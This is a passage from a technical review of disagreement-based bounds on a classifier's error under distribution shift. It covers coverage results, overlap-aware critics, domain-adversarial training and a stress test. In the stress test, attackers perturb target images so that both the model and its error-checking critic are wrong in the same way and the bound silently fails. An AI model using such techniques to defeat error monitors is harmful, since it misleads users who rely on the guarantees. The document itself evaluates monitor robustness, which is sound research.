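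### Does the failure rate stay below $\delta$?

If the critic assumption holds, the theorem limits the probability of an invalid bound to $\delta$. Rosenfeld and Garg, again excluding the domain-adversarial models, report that the share of invalid bounds stayed at or below $\delta$ across a range of $\delta$ values.

This test is easy to pass when $\delta$ is large. Dropping the sample correction is the same as setting $\delta = 1$, which makes $\log(1/\delta)$ zero. At that setting, the logit bound failed in 24% of cases, which is far below the permitted 100% but would worry most users.

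Small values of $\delta$ are a better test of the critic assumption, because the correction grows very slowly as $\delta$ shrinks. With 10,000 inputs from each domain, a bound that is 0.10 too low before the correction stays invalid until $\delta$ falls below about $10^{-17}$. So if the assumption clearly fails on some share of shifts, the violation rate levels off near that share instead of falling towards zero with $\delta$.

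Ninety cases are too few to measure such small rates well. One violation is 1.1% of them, slightly above the permitted 1%. Even if the cases were independent, one violation in 90 would be compatible with a true rate of about 5%. They aren't, because they come from about 30 shifts, each tested with models from three training methods. At $\delta = 0.001$ no violations remained, but the mean absolute error rose to 0.174.

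In December 2025, Marchant and colleagues reran the experiments with the original averaging loss and their own complement loss, and got less favourable results. For small $\delta$, the bound failed more often than $\delta$ allows with both losses. The failure rate was closer to $\delta$ with the complement loss at most values of $\delta$, as we would expect from a loss that usually finds more disagreement.

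The two results may conflict less than they seem to. The 2023 comparison excluded domain-adversarial models, whereas the replication's 130 combinations of shift and model included them. Marchant and colleagues counted 13 violations among the domain-adversarial models with the averaging loss and 6 with the complement loss. If their comparison with $\delta$ pools all 130 combinations, these violations alone give rates of 10% and 4.6%. The rerun in *ODD* supports this explanation. It separated domain-adversarial models from the others, and the logit bound again failed in only one of 91 cases without domain-adversarial training.

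The few cases tested therefore support the 2023 claim for ordinary models on these benchmarks. The claim does not extend to every way of training a model, and setting $\delta = 0.001$ does not mean the bound will fail on only one shift in a thousand.

### Tightening by shrinking the critic's inputs

Moving the critic from the features to the logits cuts the mean absolute error from 0.281 to 0.150, but it also assumes that $y^*$ is no worse than the worst linear rule on the logits. There is only one logit per class, so for a ResNet-18 on a ten-class task, the critic has 10 inputs instead of 512. Coverage fell by one case in 90, which is good evidence that the added assumption is mild for models and shifts like these.

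Rosenfeld and Garg computed the bound from fewer and fewer principal components, the directions along which the features vary most, down to 1/128 of them, or four out of 512. As the number fell, the bound eventually failed on many shifts. One cannot tell from the bound itself when it becomes invalid, so they looked for a warning sign in the critic's training.

With enough components, the critic quickly learned to agree with the model on the source. With too few, it learned slowly and unevenly. Let $a_i$ be the critic's agreement with the model on the source after pass $i$ over the data, and let $m$ be the pass with the highest agreement. The validity score is

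$$\frac{a_m}{a_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{m} |a_i - a_{i-1}|}.$$

If agreement rises from 0.90 to 0.96 and then 0.98, the denominator is 0.98 and the score is 1. If agreement goes through 0.50, 0.70, 0.60, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.90, the denominator is 1.20 and the score is 0.75. Any climb without a drop scores 1, however slow it is, so the score measures only unevenness.

The score rose roughly in line with the gap between the bound and the true error. Rosenfeld and Garg kept only the bounds whose score exceeded a cut-off, and by lowering that cut-off step by step, they could trade coverage for accuracy. They say the formula was the first one they tried and expect that others could do much better.

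A high score does not prove that the bound is valid, because the score does not depend on the target labels. In the threshold example, it is the same under $g_1$ and $g_0$. A user who relies on the score assumes that the link Rosenfeld and Garg observed on these datasets between smooth training and valid bounds also holds for the next shift. The user has to choose the cut-off from shifts whose labels are known.

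### Dropping the sample correction

Dropping the correction means treating averages measured on finite samples as exact. The logit bound's mean absolute error then falls to 0.083, close to that of the best estimators, and its coverage falls to 0.756. Rosenfeld and Garg say the result is no longer a conservative bound, but they recommend it as a prediction of the error.

The figure of 0.756 also suggests that the critic assumption did not hold for all 90 models. If it had, only sampling noise could push the uncorrected value below the true error, and this would happen in at most about half of the cases where the noise is large. Only a little over 20% of the shifts had fewer than 500 target inputs. On the larger samples, noise would rarely produce a shortfall of 7 points, the average for the 22 bounds that fell below the true error.

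So the critic assumption was probably false for several of these models, and the correction hid it. Rosenfeld and Garg note that their violation rates never require this conclusion, which is true of the rates that include the correction. But someone with a very large target sample should not expect the logit bound to keep its coverage of 0.989, because much of that coverage came from the correction, which vanishes as the sample grows.

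### Assuming no extra error where the domains overlap

In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu tighten the bound by assuming that a model's mistakes in the region where source and target overlap contribute no more to target error than to source error, because the model has seen many labelled examples there. Under this assumption, the critic does not need to account for disagreement in that region.

Let $p$ and $q$ be the source and target densities, and choose a cut-off $\alpha > 0$. The overlap set contains the inputs that are reasonably common in both domains:

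$$D_\alpha = \{x : p(x) > \alpha \text{ and } q(x) > \alpha\}.$$

The disagreement discrepancy splits into a part from inside this set and a part from outside it:

$$\Delta(h, h') = \Delta_{\text{in}}(h, h') + \Delta_{\text{out}}(h, h').$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ is the share of all target inputs that lie in $D_\alpha$ and on which $h$ and $h'$ differ, minus the same share of source inputs. The other part, $\Delta_{\text{out}}$, is the overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy.

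The method needs two assumptions. One is that $\Delta_{\text{in}}(h, y^*) \leq 0$, which means that the model's mistakes inside the overlap make up no larger a share of the target than of the source. The other is the critic assumption restricted to the outside, $\Delta_{\text{out}}(h, y^*) \leq \Delta_{\text{out}}(h, c)$. Together with the identity for the target error they give

$$\epsilon_T(h) = \epsilon_S(h) + \Delta_{\text{in}}(h, y^*) + \Delta_{\text{out}}(h, y^*) \leq \epsilon_S(h) + \Delta_{\text{out}}(h, c).$$

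The sample correction is unchanged. Mishra and Liu point out that, for a given critic, the new bound is no better in theory. The improvement comes from training a different critic, one that agrees with the model in the overlap.

The assumption about the overlap is stronger than it sounds. In the original two-region example, region B holds 10% of the source but 50% of the target, and region A holds the rest. Suppose each region has size 1, so that these shares are also the densities. With $\alpha = 0.05$, both regions belong to the overlap. The error is 0.048 on the source and 0.16 on the target, so the assumption is false, and the bound is just the source error, which is below the target error. With $\alpha = 0.2$, only A belongs to the overlap. The assumption holds, and an unrestricted critic gives a valid bound of 0.448.

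The model's error rate in B is the same in both domains, and the intuition about labelled examples implies no more than that. The assumption fails because B makes up five times as much of the target as of the source. Importance weighting would have given the error of 0.16 directly.

### Weighting target inputs with a domain classifier

Ideally, one would estimate both densities and pick the smallest $\alpha$ for which the assumption holds on held-out data. Densities of image features are hard to estimate, and checking the assumption takes target labels. Mishra and Liu therefore train a small network to tell source inputs from target inputs. It outputs the probability $s(x)$ that an input comes from the target. An input that could easily have come from the source gets a low $s(x)$, and the critic's objective uses this as a weight:

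$$\frac{1}{m_S}\sum_{x \in \text{source}} -\log p_{h(x)}(x) \;+\; \frac{1}{m_T}\sum_{x \in \text{target}} s(x)\,\ell_{\text{dis}}(x).$$

The source term keeps its full weight, so in the overlap the critic learns mainly to agree. This practical version has no cut-off $\alpha$.

We can work out the effect for a critic that can choose its output separately at each input. Let $r = p(x)/q(x)$ as before. A perfect domain classifier, trained on equal numbers from each domain, gives $s(x) = 1/(1+r)$. If we divide the objective by the weight $s(x)$, we see that the critic now behaves as if the density ratio were $r(1+r)$. A loss that switched from disagreement to agreement at $r = 1$ now switches at about $r = 0.62$. With ten classes, the switch point for the averaging loss divided by $\log 2$ moves from $r = 0.80$ to $r = 0.53$.

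In the milder two-region example, region B has $r = 0.6$, the source error is 0.104 and the target error is 0.16. Without weights, the second loss makes the critic disagree in B, which gives a valid bound of 0.304. With weights, the critic agrees everywhere and the bound drops to 0.104, below the target error. This happens even with a perfect domain classifier, so better estimates of the overlap would not solve the problem.

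### What the overlap-aware bound gains and loses

Mishra and Liu first tested the method on 4,000 artificial datasets. Each had two Gaussian clouds of points in a plane, one per domain, and an irregular boundary between two classes. The amount of overlap between the clouds varied across datasets. Overlap-aware critics, unlike ordinary ones, still agreed with the model on the source when the clouds overlapped heavily. The overlap-aware bounds were tighter, and the gain was largest where the domains overlapped most.

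They then used the image datasets from 2023, with the same kinds of model and with $\delta = 0.01$. For models without domain-adversarial training, the results were:

| Version of the bound | Ordinary critic: mean absolute error | Ordinary critic: coverage | Overlap-aware critic: mean absolute error | Overlap-aware critic: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.284 | 1.000 | 0.254 | 0.989 |
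| Logits | 0.153 | 0.989 | 0.119 | 0.934 |
| Logits, no sample correction | 0.100 | 0.681 | 0.094 | 0.495 |

On the logits, the bound moved about 3 points closer to the truth on average, but the number of invalid bounds rose from one to six out of 91. Those six were too low by about 3 points on average, much less than an estimator's typical failure. Still, the failure rate of 6.6% is well above the permitted 1%. If the cases were independent and the true failure rate were 1%, the probability of six or more failures would be below 0.1%. Mishra and Liu describe the excess as marginal and limited to a small range of $\delta$, and suspect that the domain classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap.

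Without the sample correction, tightening the bound improves the mean absolute error by only half a point, while coverage drops from 0.681 to 0.495. Much of the gain in the full bound therefore comes from using up slack that the correction had provided.

Varying the domain classifier from one to four layers made little difference. The mean absolute error stayed between 0.122 and 0.128, although the classifiers told the domains apart with an average accuracy of only about 70%. Also giving less weight to overlapping source inputs changed almost nothing.

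Mishra and Liu also tried one language task, classifying online comments as toxic or not. The target was the comments that carried the dataset's label "black", and the source was the rest. They used BERT, an early language model, to compute a numerical summary of each comment, then trained a linear classifier on the source summaries. Its accuracy was about 75% on the source and 65% on the target. The ordinary bound guaranteed 58% on the target and the overlap-aware bound 63%, so both were valid. The test covers a single shift and a single small model with two possible answers. Disagreement is harder to define for a system that writes free text, since two answers can differ in wording and still mean the same thing. Mishra and Liu leave defining disagreement and overlap for such systems to future work.

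### Too much disagreement or too little

Mishra and Liu argue that ordinary critics are too pessimistic in the overlap. Marchant and colleagues argue that the losses used to train those critics find too little disagreement. Both can be right, because Mishra and Liu compare the critic's discrepancy with that of the true labels, while Marchant and colleagues compare it with the largest discrepancy any critic could reach. In the original two-region example, the true labels have a discrepancy of 0.112, and the best unrestricted critic reaches 0.40. A critic that reached only 0.30 would miss a quarter of the available disagreement, and its bound would still be 0.19 too high.

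The explanation in *ODD* is less convincing. It attributes the pessimism to a competition in the overlap, where the critic has to agree and disagree on similar inputs. The exact discrepancy determines which the critic should do everywhere except where $r = 1$, because disagreement increases it only where the target density is higher. A critic that wrongly disagrees on inputs more common in the source therefore lowers the error bound, making it less pessimistic. The scaled averaging loss can cause this mistake when there are two classes, as in the artificial datasets.

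The overlap-aware critic lowers the error bound because it also gives up disagreement on inputs that are more common in the target. On the artificial data, its total discrepancy was smaller than the ordinary critic's, so it cannot have been the worst critic available. Its bound therefore depends on the assumption about the overlap. A better loss instead raises the bound and makes the critic assumption itself more likely to hold. If a bound that is too low would harm the user, it is safer to report the larger discrepancy, unless there is separate evidence that the model's mistakes in the overlap are no more common on the target than on the source.

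## Models trained to make the two domains look alike

The divergence bound adds the source error to a distance between the domains, and domain-adversarial training trains a network to make both small. This often improves accuracy on the target. But it also makes it harder for any critic to disagree with the model more on the target than on the source, so the critic's bound can fall much further than the error.

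### How domain-adversarial training works

The network has an encoder $\phi$, which turns an input $x$ into features $z = \phi(x)$, and a head $f$, which predicts a label from the features. The model is $h(x) = f(\phi(x))$. A separate network, the discriminator, receives the features and guesses whether they came from the source or the target. The best-known version is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which Ganin and colleagues published in 2016. Each training step makes three adjustments:

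1. The encoder and the head change to reduce the error on labelled source inputs.
2. The discriminator changes to tell source features from target features more accurately.
3. The encoder changes to make the discriminator less accurate.

DANN trains the encoder, label classifier and discriminator together in a single backward pass by flipping the sign of the discriminator's gradient before it reaches the encoder. A penalty weight sets how much fooling the discriminator counts relative to predicting the source labels correctly. CDAN, a 2018 variant, also gives the discriminator the label classifier's predictions.

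*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) traces this design to the divergence bound. The encoder and head reduce the bound's first term, the source error, and the discriminator's accuracy estimates the second, the $H\Delta H$-divergence. The third term, the joint error $\lambda$, depends on target labels, so the training objective omits it.

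However, the encoder also affects the third term. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, applied the bound to classifiers that use the features of one fixed encoder. These are a subset of the classifiers the whole network could represent, so the divergence over them can't be larger than over the full class, and their joint error, $\lambda_\phi$, can't be smaller. Training selects an encoder with a low divergence, but the objective doesn't measure how well any classifier on its features would do on the target.

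The method can still work well. Johansson and colleagues cite results on a benchmark where the source is plain handwritten digits and the target is digits laid over photographs. Accuracy is above 55% with training on the source alone, above 80% with unlabelled target inputs, and above 95% with target labels.

### From discriminators to critics

Rosenfeld and Garg predicted that their bound would be less reliable for such models, because every critic can be turned into a discriminator. Take a critic $c$, and guess "target" where it disagrees with the model and "source" where it agrees. On an equal mix of source and target inputs, the accuracy of these guesses is

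$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 - \epsilon_S(h,c)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon_T(h,c) = \frac{1 + \Delta(h,c)}{2}.$$

If no discriminator has accuracy above $a$, then no critic has a discrepancy above $2a - 1$.

In the earlier numerical example, with source error 0.05, target error 0.30 and 10,000 held-out inputs per domain, the critic's discrepancy was 0.28 and the bound was 0.364. The matching discriminator is right 64% of the time. Suppose engineers retrain the model with a domain-adversarial penalty until no discriminator is right more than 55% of the time. Every critic's discrepancy is then at most 0.10. If the source error stays at 0.05, the bound is at most $0.05 + 0.10 + 0.034 = 0.184$. If retraining also cuts the target error to 0.25, the model has improved, but its target error now exceeds the bound, which held before retraining.

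This argument requires that no discriminator can exceed 55% accuracy. Low accuracy for the discriminator used in training does not establish this, because the encoder may have learned to defeat only that one. A new discriminator, trained from scratch on the finished features, might do better, and a critic might then find a discrepancy above 0.10.

If the source and target features have exactly the same distribution, no discriminator can do better than chance. The model and the critic both depend only on the features, so they disagree equally often in both domains and every critic has discrepancy 0. The bound is then the source error plus the sample correction, whichever critic class or loss we use. But the true labels depend on the input itself, so $\Delta(h, y^*)$ can still be large.

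### Matched features with opposite labels

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the training objective is perfectly satisfied and the model is always wrong on the target. The source inputs are uniform on $[-1, 0]$, with label 1 above $-0.5$ and 0 below. The target inputs are uniform on $[1, 2]$, with label 1 below 1.5 and 0 above. An interval classifier that predicts 1 between $-0.5$ and $1.5$ is correct in both domains, so covariate shift holds and $\lambda = 0$ for intervals. The encoder shifts each domain onto $[0,1]$:

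$$\phi(x) = \begin{cases} x + 1 & \text{if } x \leq 0, \\ x - 1 & \text{if } x > 0. \end{cases}$$

Both sets of features are now uniform on $[0,1]$, but the correct label is 1 above 0.5 for the source and 1 below 0.5 for the target. For example, the inputs $-0.25$ and $1.75$ both become $0.75$, although their labels are 1 and 0. At every value of $z$, any classifier on $z$ is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two errors sum to 1. A classifier with no source error therefore has target error 1. The encoder has reduced the divergence to 0 but raised the joint error from 0 to 1.

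Without the sample correction, the critic's bound here is 0. A critic on the original inputs could be the interval itself, which agrees with the model on the whole source and disagrees on the whole target, giving the correct bound of 1.

A different encoder could send each target input to $2 - x$. The features would again match perfectly, but this time the labels would too, so the target error would be 0. Both encoders achieve the same value of the training objective.

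Johansson and colleagues show the same ambiguity with an encoder that only chooses which of two coordinates to keep. The label is 1 when the second coordinate is positive. The two coordinates always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target, but each coordinate alone has the same distribution in both domains. A head that uses the second coordinate can be right in both domains, while one that uses the first can fit the source perfectly by predicting 1 when that coordinate is negative, but will be wrong on every target input.

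In both examples, covariate shift holds for the inputs but not for the features, because the encoder gives the same features to inputs with different labels. Johansson and colleagues measure the effect with $\eta$, the excess target information loss. It is the model's error on the target minus the error it would have if target features had the same labels as identical source features. In the example with intervals, $\eta = 1 - 0 = 1$.

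When the features match perfectly, $\eta$ equals $\epsilon_T(h) - \epsilon_S(h)$, which is $\Delta(h, y^*)$. A critic's discrepancy should therefore be at least $\eta$, but every critic on the features has discrepancy 0. We can't measure $\eta$ without target labels. It is 0 if the encoder is invertible, meaning that each feature value comes from only one input, but such an encoder can't make separate domains overlap. Johansson and colleagues suggest penalizing features that don't contain enough information to reconstruct the input. They expect this to limit $\eta$ but haven't proved that it does.

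### When the label proportions differ

Matching the features is certain to cause errors if the labels occur in different proportions in the two domains. For binary tasks, Zhao and colleagues proved that

$$\epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_T(h) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\big)^2$$

whenever the first distance is at least as large as the second. Here $Y_S$ and $Y_T$ are the label distributions, $Z_S$ and $Z_T$ are the feature distributions, and $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share nothing. The closer the features, the larger this lower limit on the combined error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which match features and minimise source error are fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ.

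Suppose label 1 makes up 50% of the source and 90% of the target. With perfectly matched features, the theorem implies that the source and target errors sum to at least 0.073. A direct count gives a much higher minimum. Because the features have the same distribution in both domains, the model predicts label 1 equally often in each. If it makes no source errors, it predicts 1 half the time, so it mislabels at least 40% of the target. With 10,000 held-out inputs per domain, the critic's upper bound on target error would be 0.034.

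Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is not always tight. In their example, the label proportions are equal, so the theorem gives a lower bound of 0, but the errors sum to 1.

When DANN was trained on four pairings of three datasets of digits, which had different label proportions, its accuracy on the target rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while its accuracy on the source training data kept rising. This fits the theorem, but other differences between the datasets could also contribute.

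Johansson and colleagues varied the label proportions by removing more and more digit classes from the target. When source and target were otherwise the same dataset, DANN's target error rose steadily as they removed classes. When the target digits were laid over photographs, DANN helped at first, but as they removed more classes it eventually did no better than training on the source alone.

They then froze DANN's encoder and fitted a new head to target labels. The new head did almost as well as a network trained entirely on target labels, so the features still contained most of the information needed to classify the target. The critic's bound can still be invalid in this case. In the example with intervals, a head that predicts 1 below 0.5 gets every target label right, but it disagrees with the model on every source and target point, so its discrepancy as a critic is 0.

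### Coverage on domain-adversarial models

In 2023, Rosenfeld and Garg tested models trained with DANN and CDAN on their 11 image datasets, with $\delta = 0.01$:

| Method | Coverage | Mean absolute error | Average shortfall when too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.017 | 0.108 | 0.109 |
| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | 0.183 | 0.084 | 0.100 |
| Confidence optimal transport (COT) | 0.183 | 0.081 | 0.097 |
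| Critic on features | 1.000 | 0.192 | none |
| Critic on logits | 0.750 | 0.094 | 0.053 |
| Critic on logits, no sample correction | 0.417 | 0.064 | 0.089 |

The coverage figures are consistent with 60 cases that used domain-adversarial training, so the logit bound failed in 15 of them. Without domain-adversarial training, it failed in one of 90 cases. Some of the models in those 90 cases also trained on unlabelled target inputs, so access to target inputs alone does not explain the failures.

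The critics found too little disagreement on these models, so the logit bound's lower mean absolute error (0.094, compared with 0.150 on the other models) does not mean that the bound improved. The table implies that, without the sample correction, the logit bound was on average about 4 percentage points below the true error here and about 5 points above it on the other models. Even so, the full logit bound was valid far more often than the confidence-based estimates, and its failures were about half as large.

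In their 2025 replication, Marchant and colleagues report 13 invalid logit bounds for domain-adversarial models with the older averaging loss and 6 with the newer complement loss, but they do not state how many of these models they tested. If the five training methods had equal shares of the 130 combinations, there were 52 domain-adversarial models, and the failure rates were 25% and 12%. The 25% rate would match the one from 2023.

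The newer loss avoided more than half of the failures, so domain-adversarial training was not their only cause. In many cases, the logits still allowed enough disagreement for a valid bound, but training with the older loss did not find it. The remaining six failures may have occurred because no linear critic on the logits could disagree enough, or because training with the newer loss also did not find all the disagreement available.

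The feature critic's perfect coverage shows that DANN and CDAN had not matched the features completely. If they had, the feature critic's bound would have fallen to the source error plus the sample correction, as the logit bound did. The features have many more dimensions than the logits, so the domains can still differ in their features even when their logits look alike.

This safety makes the bound much looser. The feature bound was on average 19 percentage points above the true error, so a model with a true error of 0.20 would typically get a bound near 0.39. The sample correction accounts for about 11 of those 19 points, so the bound may hold partly because the samples were small.

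Sixty valid bounds are also limited evidence, because a true failure rate of 5% could produce this result even if the cases were independent. Rosenfeld and Garg used the standard settings for DANN and CDAN and chose among models by their performance on the source. A larger penalty weight or a better discriminator could match the features more closely and make the feature critic fail too.

### A training target is weaker evidence

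A low critic discrepancy is useful evidence for an ordinary model because training did not aim to produce it. Domain-adversarial training tries to make the discrepancy low, and it can succeed in two ways. The encoder may remove irrelevant differences, such as the photographs behind the digits, or it may give the same features to inputs with different labels. The discrepancy can be equally low in both cases. The second can happen without anyone intending harm, because the engineers are trying to make the model work on the target.

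Testing the critic on held-out inputs can show whether a low discrepancy was specific to the training sample, but it doesn't solve this problem, because an encoder that matches the two distributions will also match new samples from them.

The problem is even more direct for the method of Zhang and colleagues, which trains the encoder to reduce a margin-based version of the disagreement discrepancy. A low critic bound for such a model mostly shows that training reduced this discrepancy.

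Choosing between finished models by their bounds can have a similar effect. Suppose two models both have source error 0.05. The first has a critic discrepancy of 0.20 and a target error of 0.20, and the second has a critic discrepancy of 0.08 and a target error of 0.30. Without the sample correction, their bounds are 0.25 and 0.13. An engineer who picks the model with the lower bound deploys the worse one, because its bound is invalid: 0.13 is below its target error of 0.30.

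## Target inputs altered by an attacker

Domain-adversarial training can keep the critic from detecting mistakes by changing the encoder until target features resemble source features. An attacker who can't change the model can try to get the same effect by changing the target inputs. In December 2025, Marchant and colleagues tested this by altering images to push the bound below the true error. Rosenfeld and Garg had written that their bound "holds effectively 100% of the time", but nobody had chosen the target images in their tests based on the model.

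### What the attacker knows and may change

The attack in this stress test uses the model's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the model's output, as well as the critic and the procedure that trains it. It also uses the correct label of every target image. Requiring the labels is somewhat realistic, because people who make an input usually know what it is, as a spammer does when writing spam.

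With this knowledge, the attacker may alter a fixed share of the target images, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255. That is four levels on the usual 256-level brightness scale, a change people rarely notice. The altered images include some that the user trains the critic on and some held-out images that the user measures its disagreement on. The attacker can't change the source images, the model or the correct labels.

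*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) points out that detectors of altered inputs often look convincing against fixed attacks but fail once the attacker knows the detector, so evidence for a detector has to include an attack adapted to it. The same standard applies to a critic, which detects mistakes. Marchant and colleagues meet this standard by retraining the critic throughout the attack, so the alterations have to work against a critic already trained on altered images.

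### The objective

Let $U$ be the computed bound. The attacker wants $U$ minus the true error to be as small as possible, and the bound is invalid once the difference is negative. Written out,

$$U - \hat\epsilon_T(h) = \big[\hat\epsilon_S(h) - \hat\epsilon_S(h,c) + \text{sample correction}\big] + \hat\epsilon_T(h,c) - \hat\epsilon_T(h).$$

As long as the critic $c$ is fixed, nothing in the square brackets depends on the target images. The attacker therefore minimises the last two terms, the critic's disagreement with the model on the target minus the model's error there. Each image adds one of three values to this difference:

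| Model's prediction | Critic | Contribution of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Agrees with the model | $-1$ |
| Wrong | Disagrees with the model | 0 |
| Right | Agrees with the model | 0 |
| Right | Disagrees with the model | $+1$ |

To break the bound, the attacker needs images that the model gets wrong and on which the critic makes the same mistake. If the critic disagrees with the model on a misclassified image, the bound rises along with the error.

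In the earlier example, the critic disagreed with the model on 30% of the target, and the bound was 0.364. Suppose the true target error is 0.30, and an attacker alters a random share $f$ of the target images so that the model and the critic make the same mistake on each one. The error becomes $0.30(1-f) + f$, and the disagreement falls to $0.30(1-f)$. The bound then exceeds the error by $0.064 - f$, so it fails if the attacker succeeds on more than 6.4% of the images. With $f = 0.25$, the error is 0.475 and the bound is 0.289.

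### Altering images and retraining the critic in turn

Neither count in the objective has a useful gradient, and the critic is produced by training. Marchant and colleagues therefore replace the counts with smooth losses and alternate between two steps.

1. They alter the selected held-out images. For each one they compute the gradient, with respect to the pixels, of an objective with two parts. One part raises the cross-entropy between the model's output and the correct label, which makes the model wrong. The other raises the disagreement loss between the model and the critic, which is high when the two agree. They take a step along the gradient and then clip every pixel back to within 4/255 of its original value.
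2. They alter the selected training images from the target in the same way, and retrain the critic on the result.

The second part of the objective uses the model's predicted label, which changes abruptly between classes and so has no gradient. The attack replaces the label with a Gumbel-softmax sample, made by adding random noise to the model's scores and passing the result through a softmax. The sample is close to a single label but varies smoothly with the pixels.

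The procedure is greedy. Retraining the critic also changes how often it disagrees with the model on the source, which is one of the terms in the square brackets, but the pixel gradients ignore this change. An attack that accounted for how retraining changes the critic could be stronger.

### Settings

Marchant and colleagues used eight of the eleven datasets from 2023. They left out two whose kind of shift resembled another dataset's, and the tissue images because that task has only two classes, which makes the competing disagreement losses identical. They replaced the tissue images with iWildCam, a set of camera-trap photographs of animals in which the target images come from different cameras than the source images. The original models and data splits were not available, so the team trained new ResNets and DenseNets following the published description, using ordinary training on the source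 data only. The critics were linear and took the logits as input.

The datasets gave 17 source-target pairs. For each pair, the attack altered none, 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the target images. It ran for 20 steps with five passes of critic training in each, for a total of 100 passes, the same as in the tests without an attack. The bound was then computed with the averaging, uniform and complement losses. The tabulated attacks all used the complement loss, both in the objective and to train the critic that the attacker tries to fool.

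### One shift in full

CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.1 is a later collection made to resemble it. Without an attack, the model misclassifies 9.3% of the CIFAR-10.1 images, and all three bounds are valid.

| Share of images altered | True error | Bound, complement loss | Bound, averaging loss | Bound, uniform loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.093 | 0.287 | 0.194 | 0.149 |
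| 12.5% | 0.151 | 0.285 | 0.214 | 0.154 |
| 25% | 0.219 | 0.241 | 0.187 | 0.136 |
| 50% | 0.357 | 0.285 | 0.202 | 0.154 |

The true error almost quadruples, while none of the bounds ends up more than a percentage point above its starting value. The averaging and uniform losses give invalid bounds once a quarter of the images are altered. The complement loss gives a valid bound until half are altered, when its bound is 0.072 below the true error. That bound implies that the model is right on at least 71% of the images, but it is right on only 64%.

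The bound of 0.287 is the sum of 0.118 for the source error and sample correction and 0.169 for the critic's discrepancy. At 50%, the discrepancy is 0.154 and the other two terms total 0.131. The attack can't affect the source error or the sample correction, so the rise of 0.013 in their total must come from something else that varied between runs, such as how the data were split. Differences of this size between neighbouring cells of the table mean little, and the dip to 0.241 at 25% may be partly noise too.

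If the model's error rate on unaltered images stays at 9.3%, its error rate on altered images is about 62% when half the images are altered and about 56% when 12.5% are. For most of the images that the attack caused the model to misclassify, the critics' predictions changed in the same way as the model's, so these errors did not count as disagreement.

### How many bounds failed

Over all 17 pairs, the number of invalid bounds is:

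| Share of images altered | Complement loss | Averaging loss | Uniform loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 12.5% | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 25% | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 13 |

In Marchant and colleagues' table, their loss has the fewest violations at attack fractions of 25% and 50%. It ties with the averaging loss at 12.5%, and without an attack it has one violation while the averaging loss has none. Marchant and colleagues nevertheless write that their loss has the fewest violations at every attack fraction.

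The counts also make the complement loss look better than it is, because a bound of 1 can't fail. On seven of the 17 pairs (the three from CIFAR-100, the three from OfficeHome and the one from iWildCam), the complement loss gave a vacuous bound of exactly 1.000 at every attack fraction, including 0%. All the violations for the complement and averaging losses are on the other ten pairs. With half the images altered, the complement loss failed on five of these ten and the averaging loss on all ten. The uniform loss had already failed on all ten with 25% altered.

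Without an attack, the uniform loss gave valid bounds, ranging from 0.461 to 0.822, on all seven pairs where the complement loss was vacuous. Its bounds were the most informative on those shifts even though it finds the least disagreement, but they were too low on five of the remaining ten pairs. The user cannot tell from the unlabelled data which of the two situations applies.

### More slack, but no better at tracking the error

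The table shows how the attack changes the bounds for a few of the ten informative pairs. Each cell gives the value with no images altered, then with half altered. Entity13, entity30 and living17 are built from ImageNet, with the same broad categories in both domains but different subtypes. In the satellite pair, the target images come from later years.

| Shift | True error | Bound, complement loss | Bound, averaging loss |
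|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to pixelated images | 0.320 to 0.489 | 0.769 to 0.653 | 0.479 to 0.439 |
| Entity13 | 0.465 to 0.697 | 0.442 to 0.470 | 0.484 to 0.449 |
| Entity30 | 0.648 to 0.812 | 0.718 to 0.705 | 0.715 to 0.619 |
| Living17 | 0.695 to 0.837 | 0.771 to 0.801 | 0.849 to 0.750 |
| Satellite images, 2016–18 | 0.471 to 0.717 | 0.953 to 0.925 | 0.745 to 0.697 |

In all five rows, the true error rises by at least 14 points, while the bound from the averaging loss falls. The bound from the complement loss rises or falls slightly, except on the pixelated images, where it drops by almost 12 points.

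Whether a complement-loss bound stayed valid under attack depended on how loose it was to begin with. The five that were still valid with half the images altered had started at least 0.288 above the true error. The five that failed had started at most 0.211 above it, and one of these was already below the true error before any images were altered. The complement loss therefore helps under attack mostly because its critics find more disagreement on the unaltered images, which leaves more room for the error to rise before it exceeds the bound. That extra room also makes the bound less precise, by the same amount, on every target that nobody attacks.

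Marchant and colleagues also rank the losses by the discrepancy each one reaches. Their own loss reached the highest discrepancy in 87.5% of cases without an attack, and in all cases with half the images altered. But the ranking compares the losses only with each other. On half of the informative pairs, even the top-ranked loss did not reach the discrepancy of the true labels.

The critics detected some attacks. When the target was CIFAR-100 images with altered contrast, the discrepancy found with the uniform loss rose from 0.200 to 0.399 as the attack grew stronger. The bound rose from 0.481 to 0.682 and stayed above the true error, which rose from 0.330 to 0.616. The altered images evidently differed from source images in a way that a linear critic on the logits could detect.

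### A failure without an attack

On unaltered entity13 images, the complement loss gave a bound of 0.442, which is below the true error of 0.465. The averaging loss gave a valid bound of 0.484. Both losses train the same kind of critic on the same logits, so a critic with a discrepancy of about 0.23 was available, but training with the complement loss reached only 0.187. One would expect this sort of failure from a non-convex loss.

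The averaging loss gave a bound only 0.019 above the error, and that bound includes a sample correction. If 10,000 inputs were held out from each domain, the correction would be 0.034, which is larger than the margin, so even this critic's discrepancy would be smaller than that of the true labels. Taking the largest discrepancy over all the losses would have prevented this one violation but none of those on altered images, because wherever the complement loss failed under attack, the other two losses failed as well.

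### How an altered image can escape the critic

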